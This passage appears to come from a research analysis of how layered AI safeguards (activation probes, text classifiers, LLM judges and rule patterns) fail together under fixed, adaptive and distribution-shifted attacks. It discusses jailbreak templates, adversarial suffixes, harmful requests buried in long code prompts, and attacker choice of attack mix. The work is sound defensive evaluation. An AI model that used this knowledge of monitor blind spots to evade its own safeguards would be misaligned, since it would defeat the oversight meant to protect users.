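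The main text of the Gemini paper reports neither joint misses nor a correlation, and neither can be calculated from the separate miss rates. On short attack prompts, Flash and the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments each missed 8.58%. If they failed independently, about 0.7% of the prompts would get past both, but the joint rate could be anywhere from zero to 8.58%. On a collection of known jailbreaks, Flash missed 8.74% and the probe 2.41%, so the joint rate could be anywhere from zero to 2.41%.

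*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) looked for conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical problems. Most such conversations are not attacks. The system ranked conversations by their scores from a probe on Llama 3.3 70B, sent those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language-model classifier, and averaged the two scores.

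The combination did better than either detector alone, even when the classifier was weaker than the probe. McKenzie and colleagues take this as a sign that the two make different types of errors. In the normal-distribution model above, however, an equal-weight average can help even when the scores are strongly correlated. If the weaker detector separates the two classes 90% as well as the stronger one, the average beats the stronger one as long as the correlation is below about 0.8. The gain is therefore evidence that the scores are not nearly identical, which is a much weaker conclusion than independence.

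### Joint misses on agent actions

Yang counted joint misses directly, but the safeguards screened the actions of AI agents, and none of them was a probe. One safeguard was a rule layer of 174 text patterns. The other four were general chat models acting as judges: Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5. Each safeguard could allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review.

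The 1,119 test actions included 560 that a safeguard should block. Yang hid the written description of each action from the judges because 126 descriptions of harmful actions contained a word that revealed the threat. These shared hints could have changed how often the judges failed together.

Four of the ten possible pairs show the pattern. The expected numbers come from multiplying the separate miss rates.

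| Pair | "Review" counts as | Separate misses out of 560 | Joint misses expected under independence | Joint misses measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | a catch | 75 and 59 | 7.9 | 7 |
| Rules and Opus | a miss | 78 and 61 | 8.5 | 7 |
| Haiku and Opus | a catch | 59 and 59 | 6.2 | 29 |
| Haiku and Opus | a miss | 76 and 61 | 8.3 | 35 |
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | a catch | 75 and 8 | 1.1 | 2 |
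| Rules and GPT-5.5 | a miss | 78 and 55 | 7.7 | 10 |
| Haiku and GPT-5.5 | a catch | 59 and 8 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Haiku and GPT-5.5 | a miss | 76 and 55 | 7.5 | 31 |

When a review counts as a catch, Opus misses 59 harmful actions. The rules also miss 7 of these (12%), close to their 13% miss rate on all harmful actions. Haiku misses 29 of the 59 (49%), although it misses only 11% of all harmful actions. Adding the rules to Opus therefore catches 52 of its 59 misses, and adding Haiku catches 30.

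The exact 95% interval is about 3 to 14 for the pair with 7 joint misses and about 20 to 41 for the pair with 29. The difference between the two pairs is therefore much too large to be due to chance, although the data don't rule out some dependence between the rules and Opus.

Counting reviews as misses barely affects either of these pairs, because Opus and the rules rarely send actions to review. It has a large effect on GPT-5.5, which sent 47 harmful actions to review. GPT-5.5 and Haiku share 6 misses if a person handles those reviews and 31 if nobody does. Counting the reviews as misses raises phi for this pair from 0.25 to 0.41 but lowers the ratio of measured to expected joint misses from about 7 to about 4. A reader who saw only the ratio would think the overlap had shrunk, although five times as many actions get past both judges.

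When reviews count as misses, two judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers by Yang's measure, n_mult, and the rules plus one judge are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Yang tested a DeepSeek judge on 431 of the harmful actions, and pairing it with each of the other four judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers.

This makes it risky to assume that a probe and a text classifier fail independently just because they are different models. The failures of Yang's judges overlapped heavily even though the judges came from companies that train their models separately. Anthropic, by contrast, trained its probe and its text classifiers on the same data. The probe uses activations, which Yang's judges did not have, but we can't tell from Yang's results how much that helps.

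### How far the rule and judge results hold

Opus, which appears in both of Yang's headline pairs, is the judge whose version changed during data collection. On harmful actions, phi between the rules and Opus is 0.05 for one version and -0.07 for the other, so the version change does not explain the low correlation.

Yang also collected all the Claude verdicts again, using a fixed version of each model. Each model's error rates changed a lot, but the correlations hardly changed. The older Sonnet model used in this run missed 21 harmful actions, compared with 95 for the newer one, and raised false alarms on 76 of 379 safe actions, compared with 4. With reviews counted as misses, phi was between -0.05 and 0.04 for the rules paired with each judge, and between 0.34 and 0.58 for pairs of judges.

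The rules had an advantage on 930 of the test actions, because developers had tuned them on 300 and added rules whenever one of the other 630 revealed a gap. Yang reran the analysis of those 630 without the added rules, and the results hardly changed. The rules missed more than half of the harmful actions among the remaining 189, which cover areas the rules were not written for.

A harder test used RedCode-Exec, another team's benchmark of risky shell code snippets. Of the 558 snippets that every layer in this test evaluated, the rules missed 431 and the judges each missed between 336 and 407, counting reviews as misses. On the rescaled version of n_mult, where 0 means complete overlap and 1 means independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, while pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. The rules' misses still overlapped less with a judge's than two judges' misses did with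 each other, but they were now only about halfway to independent.

Most of the extra overlap between the rules and the judges on this benchmark seems to come from some attacks being hard for both. When Yang counted reviews as catches, this shared difficulty accounted for 76% to 91% of the extra overlap. Two safeguards that work differently can therefore fail almost independently on one attack set and often fail together on a harder one. The same could happen to a probe and a text classifier, so a low phi on one benchmark may not hold on another.

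Disguised commands do not appear to explain why the judges failed together. Yang marked 65 of the 560 harmful actions as concealing a command, for example by encoding it. Among actions of similar difficulty, pairs of judges jointly missed concealed actions less often than the others. But no pair shared more than three misses on concealed actions, so this result rules out only a strong tendency for concealment to make judges fail together. Also, nobody had tuned the disguises to fool the judges.

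### What accuracy alone misses

A layer's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to the other layers. For example, a developer who already runs the three Claude judges could add either the rules or GPT-5.5.

| "Review" counts as | Missed by all three Claude judges | Rules alone miss | Rules catch of the joint misses | GPT-5.5 alone misses | GPT-5.5 catches of the joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
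| a catch | 26 | 75 of 560 | 22 | 8 of 560 | 21 |
| a miss | 32 | 78 of 560 | 28 | 55 of 560 | 13 |

If someone handles the reviews, GPT-5.5 misses about a tenth as many actions as the rules do, but it adds slightly less to the stack. For eight of the 21 actions it appears to add, GPT-5.5 requests a review. If no one handles the reviews, the rules add more than twice as much as GPT-5.5, although they are still less accurate.

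A new layer helps only on the actions that the other layers let through. With reviews counted as misses, the rules catch 86% of all harmful actions and 88% of those that the three judges miss. GPT-5.5 catches 90% of all harmful actions but only 41% of those the judges miss. Similarly, Anthropic found that a probe almost matches a small text classifier, but a developer cannot infer from this how many of that classifier's misses the probe would catch.

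A layer that uses a different mechanism can still be of little use. Yang also tried a cruder list of 50 text patterns, which missed 86% of the harmful actions. It caught 2 of the 32 actions that all three Claude judges missed.

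## Why fixed attack sets overstate the protection from layering

None of these attack sets came from people trying to beat the combination under test. A joint bypass rate measured on such a set shows how often both safeguards fail on attacks written for some other purpose. A developer usually wants to know how often both will fail against someone who knows they have to get past both. That rate can be more than a hundred times higher, even if every measurement on the fixed set was correct.

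### Three joint rates

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that three different experiments can all claim to measure whether two safeguards fail together.

| Joint rate | What the attackers work against | What the evaluator counts |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-prompt rate | Anything, provided both safeguards score the same prompts | Prompts that bypass both |
| Shared-behaviour rate | Each safeguard separately | Behaviours for which one prompt beats the probe and one prompt, perhaps a different one, beats the text classifier |
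| Assembled rate | The system with both safeguards running | Behaviours on which the attack succeeds |

The shared-prompt rate is the joint bypass rate p12 used so far, and the formula that links p12 to phi applies to it.

Suppose a red team looks for prompts that elicit 100 behaviours. It finds a working prompt for 70 of them against the probe alone, and for 50 against the text classifier alone. Forty behaviours are in both groups, so the shared-behaviour rate is 40%. The team then tests all 120 prompts against both safeguards, and 6 get past both, for a shared-prompt rate of 5%. We still don't know how many behaviours the team would find working prompts for with both safeguards running.

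The number of behaviours an attacker can get past both safeguards could be much higher than the 6 prompts indicate, because nobody wrote those prompts to beat both at once. It could also be far lower than 40, because the wording that hides a request from the text classifier may be exactly what the probe detects. An attacker might then get a behaviour past either safeguard alone but not past both together.

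The assembled rate can be higher than the shared-behaviour rate because real searches are limited and partly a matter of luck. With unlimited time, an attacker could never do better against the pair, since any prompt that beats a veto also beats each safeguard alone. Suppose two safeguards block nothing and a search succeeds on any given behaviour 80% of the time. Two separate searches both succeed on about 64 of 100 behaviours, while one search against the assembled system succeeds on about 80. An evaluator who relied on the 64 would credit the pair with protection that neither safeguard provides. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the assembled stack let through more than the separate results implied wherever there was enough data to tell.

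Unlike the shared-prompt rate, the assembled rate counts only attacks that get a harmful answer. It also depends on how long the attackers worked, what they knew and what feedback they got, so it is hard to interpret without those details.

### The attacker chooses the mix of attacks

A statement that two safeguards fail independently is always a statement about some collection of attacks. Littlewood and Strigini make this explicit for intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for hostile activity. They write the joint miss rate as an average over attacks, weighted by how likely each attack is to arrive. If attacks fall into types, and the two safeguards' misses are independent within each type, the average is

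p12 = Σ P(i) × a(i) × b(i)

where P(i) is the share of attacks that are of type i, a(i) is the probe's bypass rate on that type and b(i) is the text classifier's. A developer can lower a(i) and b(i) by improving the safeguards. The attackers decide P(i).

In an earlier example, 10% of attacks were hard only for the probe and another 10% were hard only for the text classifier. This example adds a third group, 0.1% of the total, that is hard for both. Each safeguard misses half of the attacks that are hard for it and 1% of the rest.

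| Type of attack | Share of the fixed set | Probe misses | Text classifier misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only for the probe | 10% | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Hard only for the text classifier | 10% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Hard for both | 0.1% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Easy for both | 79.9% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0.13% |

Each safeguard misses 5.9% of the attacks in the set, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same attack 0.35% of the time. They actually do so 0.13% of the time. By Yang's measure, the pair is equivalent to about 2.3 independent layers, and an evaluator could truthfully report that the two safeguards complement each other better than independent ones would. But an attacker who sends only the type of attack that is hard for both gets past them in 25% of attempts, about 190 times the rate on the fixed set.

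The evaluator would probably not anticipate this. A set of 1,000 attacks drawn from this mix has a 37% chance of containing none that are hard for both the probe and the classifier. A set of 7,000 would contain about seven such attacks, and those seven would account for fewer than two of the set's roughly nine joint bypasses.

Changing the mix can produce almost any correlation from the same pair of safeguards:

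| Mix of attacks | Each safeguard misses | Independence predicts | Both miss | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fixed set | 5.9% | 0.35% | 0.13% | -0.04 |
| Half hard only for the probe, half hard only for the text classifier | 25.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% | -0.32 |
| Half easy for both, half hard for both | 25.5% | 6.5% | 12.5% | 0.32 |
| All hard for both | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The two middle rows have the same separate rates, but their joint rates differ by a factor of 25, even though neither safeguard has changed. So asking whether a probe and a text classifier are independent makes little sense without specifying the attacks.

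Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors by type of attack instead of on an average mixture, for the reason that attackers control the mixture. They also give an upper limit that does not require independence within types. On each type, the pair cannot miss more than the better safeguard misses, so

p12 ≤ Σ P(i) × min(a(i), b(i))

For the fixed set, this limit is about 1%, which shows that the pair beats either safeguard alone. If an attacker can pick the type, only the worst entry in the sum matters, and the limit is 50%. A developer with results by type can therefore look for the row where the better safeguard is weakest, but an attacker may invent a type that is missing from the table.

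Layering helps most while attackers are still finding out which attacks are hard for both safeguards to catch. If an attacker draws at random from the fixed set's mix, the first bypass with such an attack takes about 4,000 attempts on average. Against the text classifier alone, the first bypass with an attack that is hard for it to catch takes about 20, so the second safeguard makes the search about 200 times longer. Once the search is over, the second safeguard only cuts the success rate from 50% to 25%.

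The fixed set's joint rate therefore applies to an attacker who never learns from success. Real attackers presumably search with some skill, so 4,000 is better read as the number of attempts blind guessing would take than as an estimate of how many they would need.

### Repeated attempts

Even an attacker who learns nothing can simply keep trying. If each attempt has a chance p of getting past both safeguards and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

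1 - (1 - p)^n

If two independent safeguards each miss 1% of attacks, the probability p that an attempt gets past both is 0.01%. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts then has a 63% chance of at least one success. Against only one of the safeguards, the attacker reaches the same 63% after 100 attempts.

Here the second layer means an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts, and how much that matters depends on the effort and risk each attempt involves. Nearly all of the 10,000 attempts trigger at least one safeguard, so a developer who suspends accounts after repeated flags may stop the attacker long before one gets through. An attacker with many accounts, or an automated tool that spreads out its attempts, is harder to stop this way.

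The attempts also have to differ, because resending one failed prompt 10,000 times achieves little. Attackers' chances of success can also differ widely, even when the average is 0.01% per attempt. Suppose 1% of attackers know a method that works once in a hundred attempts and everyone else has no chance. The average is still 0.01%, but after 10,000 attempts each, only 1% of attackers have succeeded, about a hundred times each.

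Littlewood and Strigini treat these two stages, before and after somebody first finds a hole, as separate random processes because intruders may exploit a known hole intensively until the owner fixes it. For language models, the worst kind of hole is a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works across many harmful requests. Anthropic's public summary, *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, explains that the company concentrated on these because they pose the greatest risk of real-world harm. A bypass rate per prompt averages over both stages and can be very low until someone publishes a working method.

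### Attacks aimed at one safeguard

Evaluators often test a new safeguard on attacks developed against one already in use, to see what the new one would add. This makes the new safeguard look more complementary than it is.

In the worked case, attackers who face only the text classifier will concentrate on attacks that are hard for it. Of these, 99% are hard only for the text classifier and 1% are also hard for the probe, and the attackers have no reason to prefer the 1%. When the evaluator tests the probe on the attacks that beat the text classifier, the probe misses only 1.5% of them. A developer who expects the probe to stop 98.5% of successful attacks once it is running could be overestimating it, because attackers will then have a reason to look for attacks that are hard for both, and the probe stops only half of those.

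Testing with attacks developed against each safeguard does not remove the bias. Suppose the evaluator collects 500 attacks developed against the text classifier and 500 developed against the probe, then runs both safeguards on all 1,000. Each misses about 26%. If the misses were independent, both safeguards would miss 6.6% of the attacks, but the joint rate is 0.7% and phi is -0.31. The safeguards appear to have almost opposite weaknesses, but nearly all of that appearance comes from how the evaluator gathered the attacks.

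This could affect the Anthropic comparison in which the probe's ranking of 7,000 red-team attacks differed more from a text classifier's than two text classifiers' rankings differed from each other. The systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues red-teamed before they introduced the probe relied on text classifiers. If the 7,000 attacks came from people working against such systems, those people were trying to fool text classifiers, not a probe. Their attacks would tend to get low scores from both text classifiers, which raises the correlation between those two, while the probe would score them about as it scores anything else. The probe may well complement text classifiers for other reasons too, but results on this attack set would overstate how much.

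Attacks developed against the pair understate the protection from layering if the evaluator keeps only those that bypassed both safeguards. Both conditional bypass rates are then 100% by definition, however little the safeguards' weaknesses overlap.

### When phi stays at zero

Adaptive attackers can weaken the protection from layering without changing phi, the correlation between the safeguards' failures, so an evaluator can't rely on phi to detect the problem.

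If two safeguards each independently miss 5% of a fixed attack set, both miss the same attack 0.25% of the time. If an adaptive attacker raises each miss rate to 95%, and the misses are still independent, both fail 90% of the time. Phi is zero and Yang's n_mult is exactly 2 in both cases. The joint miss rate is still the product of the individual rates, but it is high because both of those rates are high.

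When two safeguards each miss 95% of attacks, the overlap between their misses hardly matters. Both will miss between 90% and 95% of attacks, so layering adds little protection even with the least possible overlap. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) reaches a similar result for computer networks that run varied software to avoid shared vulnerabilities. Assuming that the vulnerabilities are independent overestimates the effort an attacker needs, but correlation had no effect on the network's security against an attacker powerful enough to exploit any vulnerability.

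Layering can protect less than expected because the safeguards fail together, or because each one's bypass rate is high under attack. A study of adaptive attacks that reported only phi could miss the second problem entirely. Developers should therefore be suspicious of any calculation that takes p1 and p2 from a fixed attack set and treats only the correlation as uncertain.

### How far fixed and adaptive results differ

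Attacks designed for a specific defence can succeed far more often than fixed attacks. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) reports that non-adaptive attacks on a pipeline of text classifiers succeeded on 0% of a set of clearly harmful requests, while an attack designed for the pipeline succeeded on 71%. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success near zero.

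Neither study paired a probe with a text classifier, so their figures don't apply directly to that combination. The studies do show that a very low attack success rate on a fixed set is weak evidence of a low rate against attackers who adapt.

Fixed attack sets can also rank defences in the wrong order, which matters to a developer choosing between two pairs of safeguards. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares models under fixed attack templates and under an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The fixed templates succeeded on 12% of behaviours against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and 74% against Google's Gemma-4-E4B, both without added defences. The trained attacker succeeded on 94% and 88% respectively, so GPT-OSS-20B no longer had its apparent advantage.

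The same paper compares two ways of training models to resist attacks. On Gemma-4-E4B, the fixed templates had similar success rates against the two, at 11% and 14%. The trained attacker's rates were 33% and 57%, a difference the fixed templates did not reveal.

Some defences held up. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the better of the two methods kept attack success at zero in both tests, while the rate for the undefended model rose from 63% to 100%. The gap between fixed-set and adaptive results varies too much across defences for an evaluator to correct a fixed-set result by a standard factor. The evaluator has to run an adaptive test, and even that measures the success rate only for the attackers who took part.

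### Human red-teaming of Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's red-teaming exercises test whole systems against adaptive attacks. Participants sent attacks to a protected model through an interface, saw the results and tried again, with rewards of up to $35,000 in the later rounds. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the production system, which includes a probe (0.005 per thousand), and five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier cascade of two text classifiers, which had no probe (0.009 per thousand).

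The paper describes the production system, which includes the probe, as the most robust of those it evaluated, but these counts don't show that it is harder to break than the cascade. If both systems were equally easy to break and the six vulnerabilities were spread at random over all the attempts, the production system would have one or none about half the time. An exact 95% interval for the ratio of the production system's rate to the cascade's runs from about 0.01 to 5, so the production system could be a hundred times harder to break or five times easier. If the measured rates were the true ones, Anthropic would need between seven and eight million attempts on each system to show the difference reliably.

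Even the oldest system in the paper, with 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, is not clearly worse than the production system by this test. If the two were equally robust, the production system would still have a count this low about 15% of the time. These calculations also treat every vulnerability as a separate discovery, so the evidence is even weaker if one participant found several related ones.

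The two systems also protected different models, Claude Opus 4 for the cascade and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the production system, so the models' own refusals may have contributed to the results. When comparing two earlier systems, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues argue that the classifiers matter much more than the model behind them. They counted attempts only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. This is sensible, but it makes the number of counted attempts depend on the system being tested. If a system refuses less, fewer participants will pass the threshold, which shrinks the denominator and raises the system's measured rate.

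The figure of one in 198,000 counts high-risk vulnerabilities, not every bypass. A method that gets past both safeguards on only three of the eight target questions does not count as a high-risk vulnerability, so the share of single prompts that got past the production system's safeguards could be much higher.

The low counts deserve more confidence if the attackers were skilled. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that red-teaming with a time limit could severely overestimate a system's security. For example, no single attack on the cascade in the bounty programme drew answers to all eight questions with a level of detail similar to an unprotected model's. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, using substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has also reported a fully automated attack that it believes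 is the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers.

Human attackers can still be effective as a group. Nasr and colleagues tested some defences with both an automated search and human participants. The search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Human attackers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. This is evidence that the assembled system is hard for attackers like these to break.

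A low attack success rate against both safeguards together is not evidence that the probe and the text classifier fail independently. Suppose a red team gets past both in 1% of attempts. This could happen if they failed independently and each missed 10%, if both missed the same 1%, or if the probe missed 1% and the text classifier missed everything. In the last two cases, the developer could remove the text classifier without letting through any more attacks, but could only discover this from each safeguard's separate verdicts on the red team's attempts.

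## Correlation under distribution shift

Both safeguards can start to miss more attacks even if no attacker adapts to them. A developer may train and calibrate a probe and a text classifier on short English prompts, then open the system to other languages, long conversations or prompts containing whole codebases. Such a distribution shift can change each safeguard's bypass rate, the dependence between their failures and the mix of attack types. Any of these changes can raise the joint bypass rate, and a phi measured before the shift doesn't show by how much.

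### The same phi at higher bypass rates

Suppose two safeguards' failures have a phi of 0.05, and a shift raises each bypass rate from 1% to 30% without changing phi.

| | Each misses 1% | Each misses 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Joint bypass rate under independence | 0.01% | 9% |
| Joint bypass rate with a phi of 0.05 | 0.06% | 10% |
| Ratio of the two | 6 | 1.1 |
| n_mult | 1.61 | 1.91 |

The joint rate rises about 170-fold. Each safeguard catches 94% of the attacks that the other misses before the shift, but only about two-thirds afterwards. The ratio and n_mult still move closer to their values under independence, so a developer who tracked only those figures would think the pair had improved. But even independent safeguards let 9% of attacks through when each has a bypass rate of 30%.

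A distribution shift can force phi to change. If a shift raises the probe's bypass rate from 1% to 88% and leaves the text classifier's at 1%, the largest attainable phi is about 0.037, so a phi that was 0.05 before the shift must fall.

### Long prompts and conversations

Kramár and colleagues found a rise to about 88% when they tested one of their probes on long prompts. They built the long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or between software repositories. The matching harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They had trained the probes in the table below on 1,928 short attacks and 41 multi-turn ones, and had set the thresholds using data that contained no long prompts. They also gave the test prompts to Gemini models acting as text classifiers.

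| Detector | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks | Misses, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Windowed attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 27.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The linear probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a few hundred harmful tokens barely affect the result when the other 900,000 are ordinary code. The attention probe also averages over the whole prompt, though it gives some tokens more weight than others. The windowed probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, so the amount of surrounding code matters much less. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts also worked, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it was 22 times as expensive.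 Probes can therefore work on long prompts, but a developer who had tested the attention probe only on short ones would not have anticipated its failure on long ones.

Whether the text classifier fails on the same data depends on the model. Flash did slightly better on long attacks than on short ones, while Flash Lite missed more than half. The separate rates limit how many attacks each pair can miss jointly:

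| Pair | Attacks | Lowest possible joint rate | Under independence | Highest possible joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe and Flash | Short | 0% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe and Flash | Long | 0% | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Attention probe and Flash Lite | Short | 0% | 1.1% | 10.0% |
| Attention probe and Flash Lite | Long | 43.3% | 48.7% | 55.4% |

On long prompts, at least 43% of attacks must get past both the attention probe and Flash Lite, no matter how correlated their failures are. Phi could be anywhere from -0.33 to 0.41, and the pair would still be nearly useless. If Flash replaces Flash Lite, the joint miss rate cannot exceed 6.1%, but Flash provides almost all of the detection, since the probe catches only 12% of long attacks.

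Multi-turn conversations, in which the harmful intent emerges over several messages, were harder for every detector in the table. If the windowed probe and Flash failed independently on both sets, the rate at which both miss an attack would rise from 0.7% on short attacks to 3.5% on multi-turn ones. Some of the increase may come from differences in the requests, because the long and multi-turn sets did not reuse those in the short set.

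Another test set does reuse the short attacks, each of which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as a story. The miss rate rose from 8.6% to 42.5% for the windowed probe and from 8.6% to 20.7% for Flash. The team had improved the rewriting prompt with an automated search, so this set falls between an ordinary distribution shift and an adaptive attack.

A shift can also increase false positives instead of misses. One of the team's other probes missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. A low bypass rate on shifted data therefore can't be interpreted without the false-positive rate on harmless data shifted in the same way.

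The same figures show that a change in the mix of attacks can raise the correlation between the safeguards' failures. Assume that the attention probe and Flash Lite fail independently on short attacks and independently on long ones. If 1% of attacks are long, the joint bypass rate is 1.6% and phi is 0.03. If that share grows to 20%, perhaps because the developer has launched a coding product, the joint rate is 10.6% and phi is 0.31. Each safeguard's bypass rate on each type of attack is unchanged, and the correlation comes entirely from pooling attacks of unequal difficulty.

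### Requests inside jailbreak templates

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested probes on the same harmful requests with and without jailbreak templates, to separate the effect of a prompt's form from that of its content. These templates are fixed texts that surround a request with role play or other misleading instructions. The probes read activations at the prompt's last token and had been trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda also tested them on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

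| Protected model | Misses, plain requests | Misses, same requests in templates | Flags on harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.0% | 27.8% | 23.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| OLMo3-7B | 5.0% | 36.4% | 36.0% |

Lowering the threshold would catch more of the requests in templates, but it would also flag more harmless look-alikes, and the probes already flag between a quarter and a third of those. The probes caught more than 99% of the requests in AdvBench, another collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so they don't generally fail on unfamiliar requests. Making the probes up to 16 times as wide raised detection by 6 points on Llama and by less than 1 point on Mistral, but lowered it by 8 points on OLMo3.

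The probes' main weakness was that they read activations at the last token of the prompt. Doda could locate the original request inside the template for 279 of the missed prompts. The probe flagged all 279 when it read the activations at the request itself, but the signal had faded by the last token. Taking the highest score from any position doesn't solve the problem, because it flagged every harmless look-alike as well as every jailbreak.

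Doda then fitted one statistical model to the sequence of activations in plain harmful prompts and another to the sequence in harmless prompts, and classified each new prompt by which model fit it better. This caught 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes had missed, but it also flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless look-alikes. Doda presents the method as a way to diagnose failures, not as a finished detector, and leaves its robustness to adaptive attacks for future work.

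Two detectors that read activations from the same model can therefore miss mostly different attacks. So a joint bypass rate for a text classifier and a last-token probe may not hold after the developer replaces the probe with one that reads the whole prompt. Doda's main results do not include a text classifier, so they can't show whether the templates that hide a request from the probe also hide it from a guard model.

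### Changes to the model and to harmless traffic

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a probe and a guard model on the same 100 harmful requests, with and without a fixed suffix computed in advance. On the open model Vicuna-7B, the suffix raised the share of requests that the middle-layer probe missed from 11% to 78%. The guard model missed 2% either way, so at most 2% of requests could get past both. But with the suffix added, the probe was no longer a useful backup in case the guard failed.

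On Llama-2, a probe of the same design missed 6% of the plain requests and 7% of those with the suffix. The guard's figures did not change, because it reads the text and not the protected model's activations. Updating the protected model therefore causes a distribution shift for the probe even if users send the same prompts, but not for a classifier that reads only the prompt. Retraining the probe for the new model isn't enough to make the old measurements valid. Alotaibi and Ahmed trained a separate probe for each model, and the two still responded very differently to the same suffix.

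A probe's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold can also change with the type of harmless prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the middle-layer probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary instructions. At that threshold, the probe flagged 26% of 100 harmless prompts that the benchmark's designers had written as counterparts to the harmful ones, and 15% of 400 prompts from a set designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. A bypass rate reported "at a 1% false-positive rate" is therefore incomplete without a description of the harmless prompts used to measure that 1%.

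A threshold chosen on one set of prompts can fail on another if the detector responds largely to topic or style. One early-layer probe separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.87, but separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. The flag rate of a detector like this can change whenever users start to discuss something new.

### Rules outside their own territory

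Yang's is the only one of these studies to count joint misses under a distribution shift that no attacker caused, though it tested text patterns and language-model judges rather than probes. The patterns missed about 6% of harmful actions in each of the two collections their developers had used for tuning or patching. On an external collection covering cloud accounts, databases and software deployment, which the patterns were not written for, they missed 46 of 87 harmful actions (52.9%).

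With reviews counted as misses, Yang's published figures imply that Haiku missed 9 of those 87 actions and that the patterns caught only 2 of the 9. On the other two collections combined, the patterns caught 60 of Haiku's 67 misses. The patterns caught a smaller share of Haiku's misses in the external collection mostly because their overall bypass rate was higher there, at a little over half of all harmful actions. Even if their failures had been independent of Haiku's, they would have caught only about 4 of the 9.

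The evidence that dependence also increased is weaker. Yang's rescaled n_mult, which is 1 under independence, ranges from 0.86 to 1.10 across all the data when the patterns are paired with each of the four judges. On the external collection alone, values calculated from the published figures range from about 0.3 to 1.2, compared with 0 to 0.55 for pairs of judges. Yang notes that 87 actions are too few to distinguish the two kinds of pair there. The clearer move away from independence was on RedCode-Exec, where the patterns and a judge were only about halfway to independent.

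Pooling the three collections may also have hidden some dependence. For the patterns and Opus, with reviews counted as catches, the odds ratio across all 560 harmful actions is 0.86, which suggests slightly complementary failures, but it rises to 2.18 when actions are compared only within the same collection. The patterns did worst on the external collection, where the judges missed fewer actions than elsewhere, so pooling makes their weaknesses look more different than they are within any one collection. The within-collection figure is not statistically significant (p = 0.17), but Haiku and Sonnet show the same reversal or a similar increase. The pooled correlation would be the wrong one to use for a deployment that mostly received actions like those in a single collection.

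None of these studies reports in its main results how often a probe and a text classifier miss the same attacks after a shift that no attacker designed. The separate bypass rates show that both detectors got worse on long prompts and that only the probe got worse with the suffix on Vicuna, but they can't show how the dependence between their misses changes.

### Testing for a shift before deployment

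A developer can prepare for changes in the mix of attacks by reporting the joint misses and the number of attacks tested for each type. The developer can then weight each type's joint miss rate by its new share to get the overall rate for any new mix, without assuming anything about phi. This requires enough attacks of each type, since no joint misses among 40 attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

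Joint failures are harder to measure for attack types that nobody has seen yet. The usual random split into training and test data puts every known type in both, so it measures performance on familiar attacks. To imitate an unfamiliar type, the developer can remove one type from the training and calibration data of both safeguards, retrain them, and count the joint misses on the removed type. Repeating this for every type gives a range of results, which is more informative than the average because the next new type may resemble the worst case.

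Neither safeguard may have trained on the removed type. If conversations of that type are excluded only from the probe's training data, the text classifier still has the advantage of having trained on them, and the measured joint failure rate will be too low. Evaluators can't ensure this exclusion when the text classifier is a general chat model, because they don't control its training data. They can instead hold out a period, for example by training on attacks collected before June and testing on those first seen afterwards, provided the chat model also predates the test attacks.

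Held-out data can overlap with training data in less obvious ways. Kramár and colleagues had 2,147 long attacks, but 1,711 contained requests that also appeared in the short training prompts, so they excluded these from the long-prompt evaluation. Otherwise, a probe could have done well by recognizing a request from training, even though the code around it was new. They also took harmless training prompts from one Google product and harmless test prompts from another, so that the false-positive rates would also reflect a change of setting.

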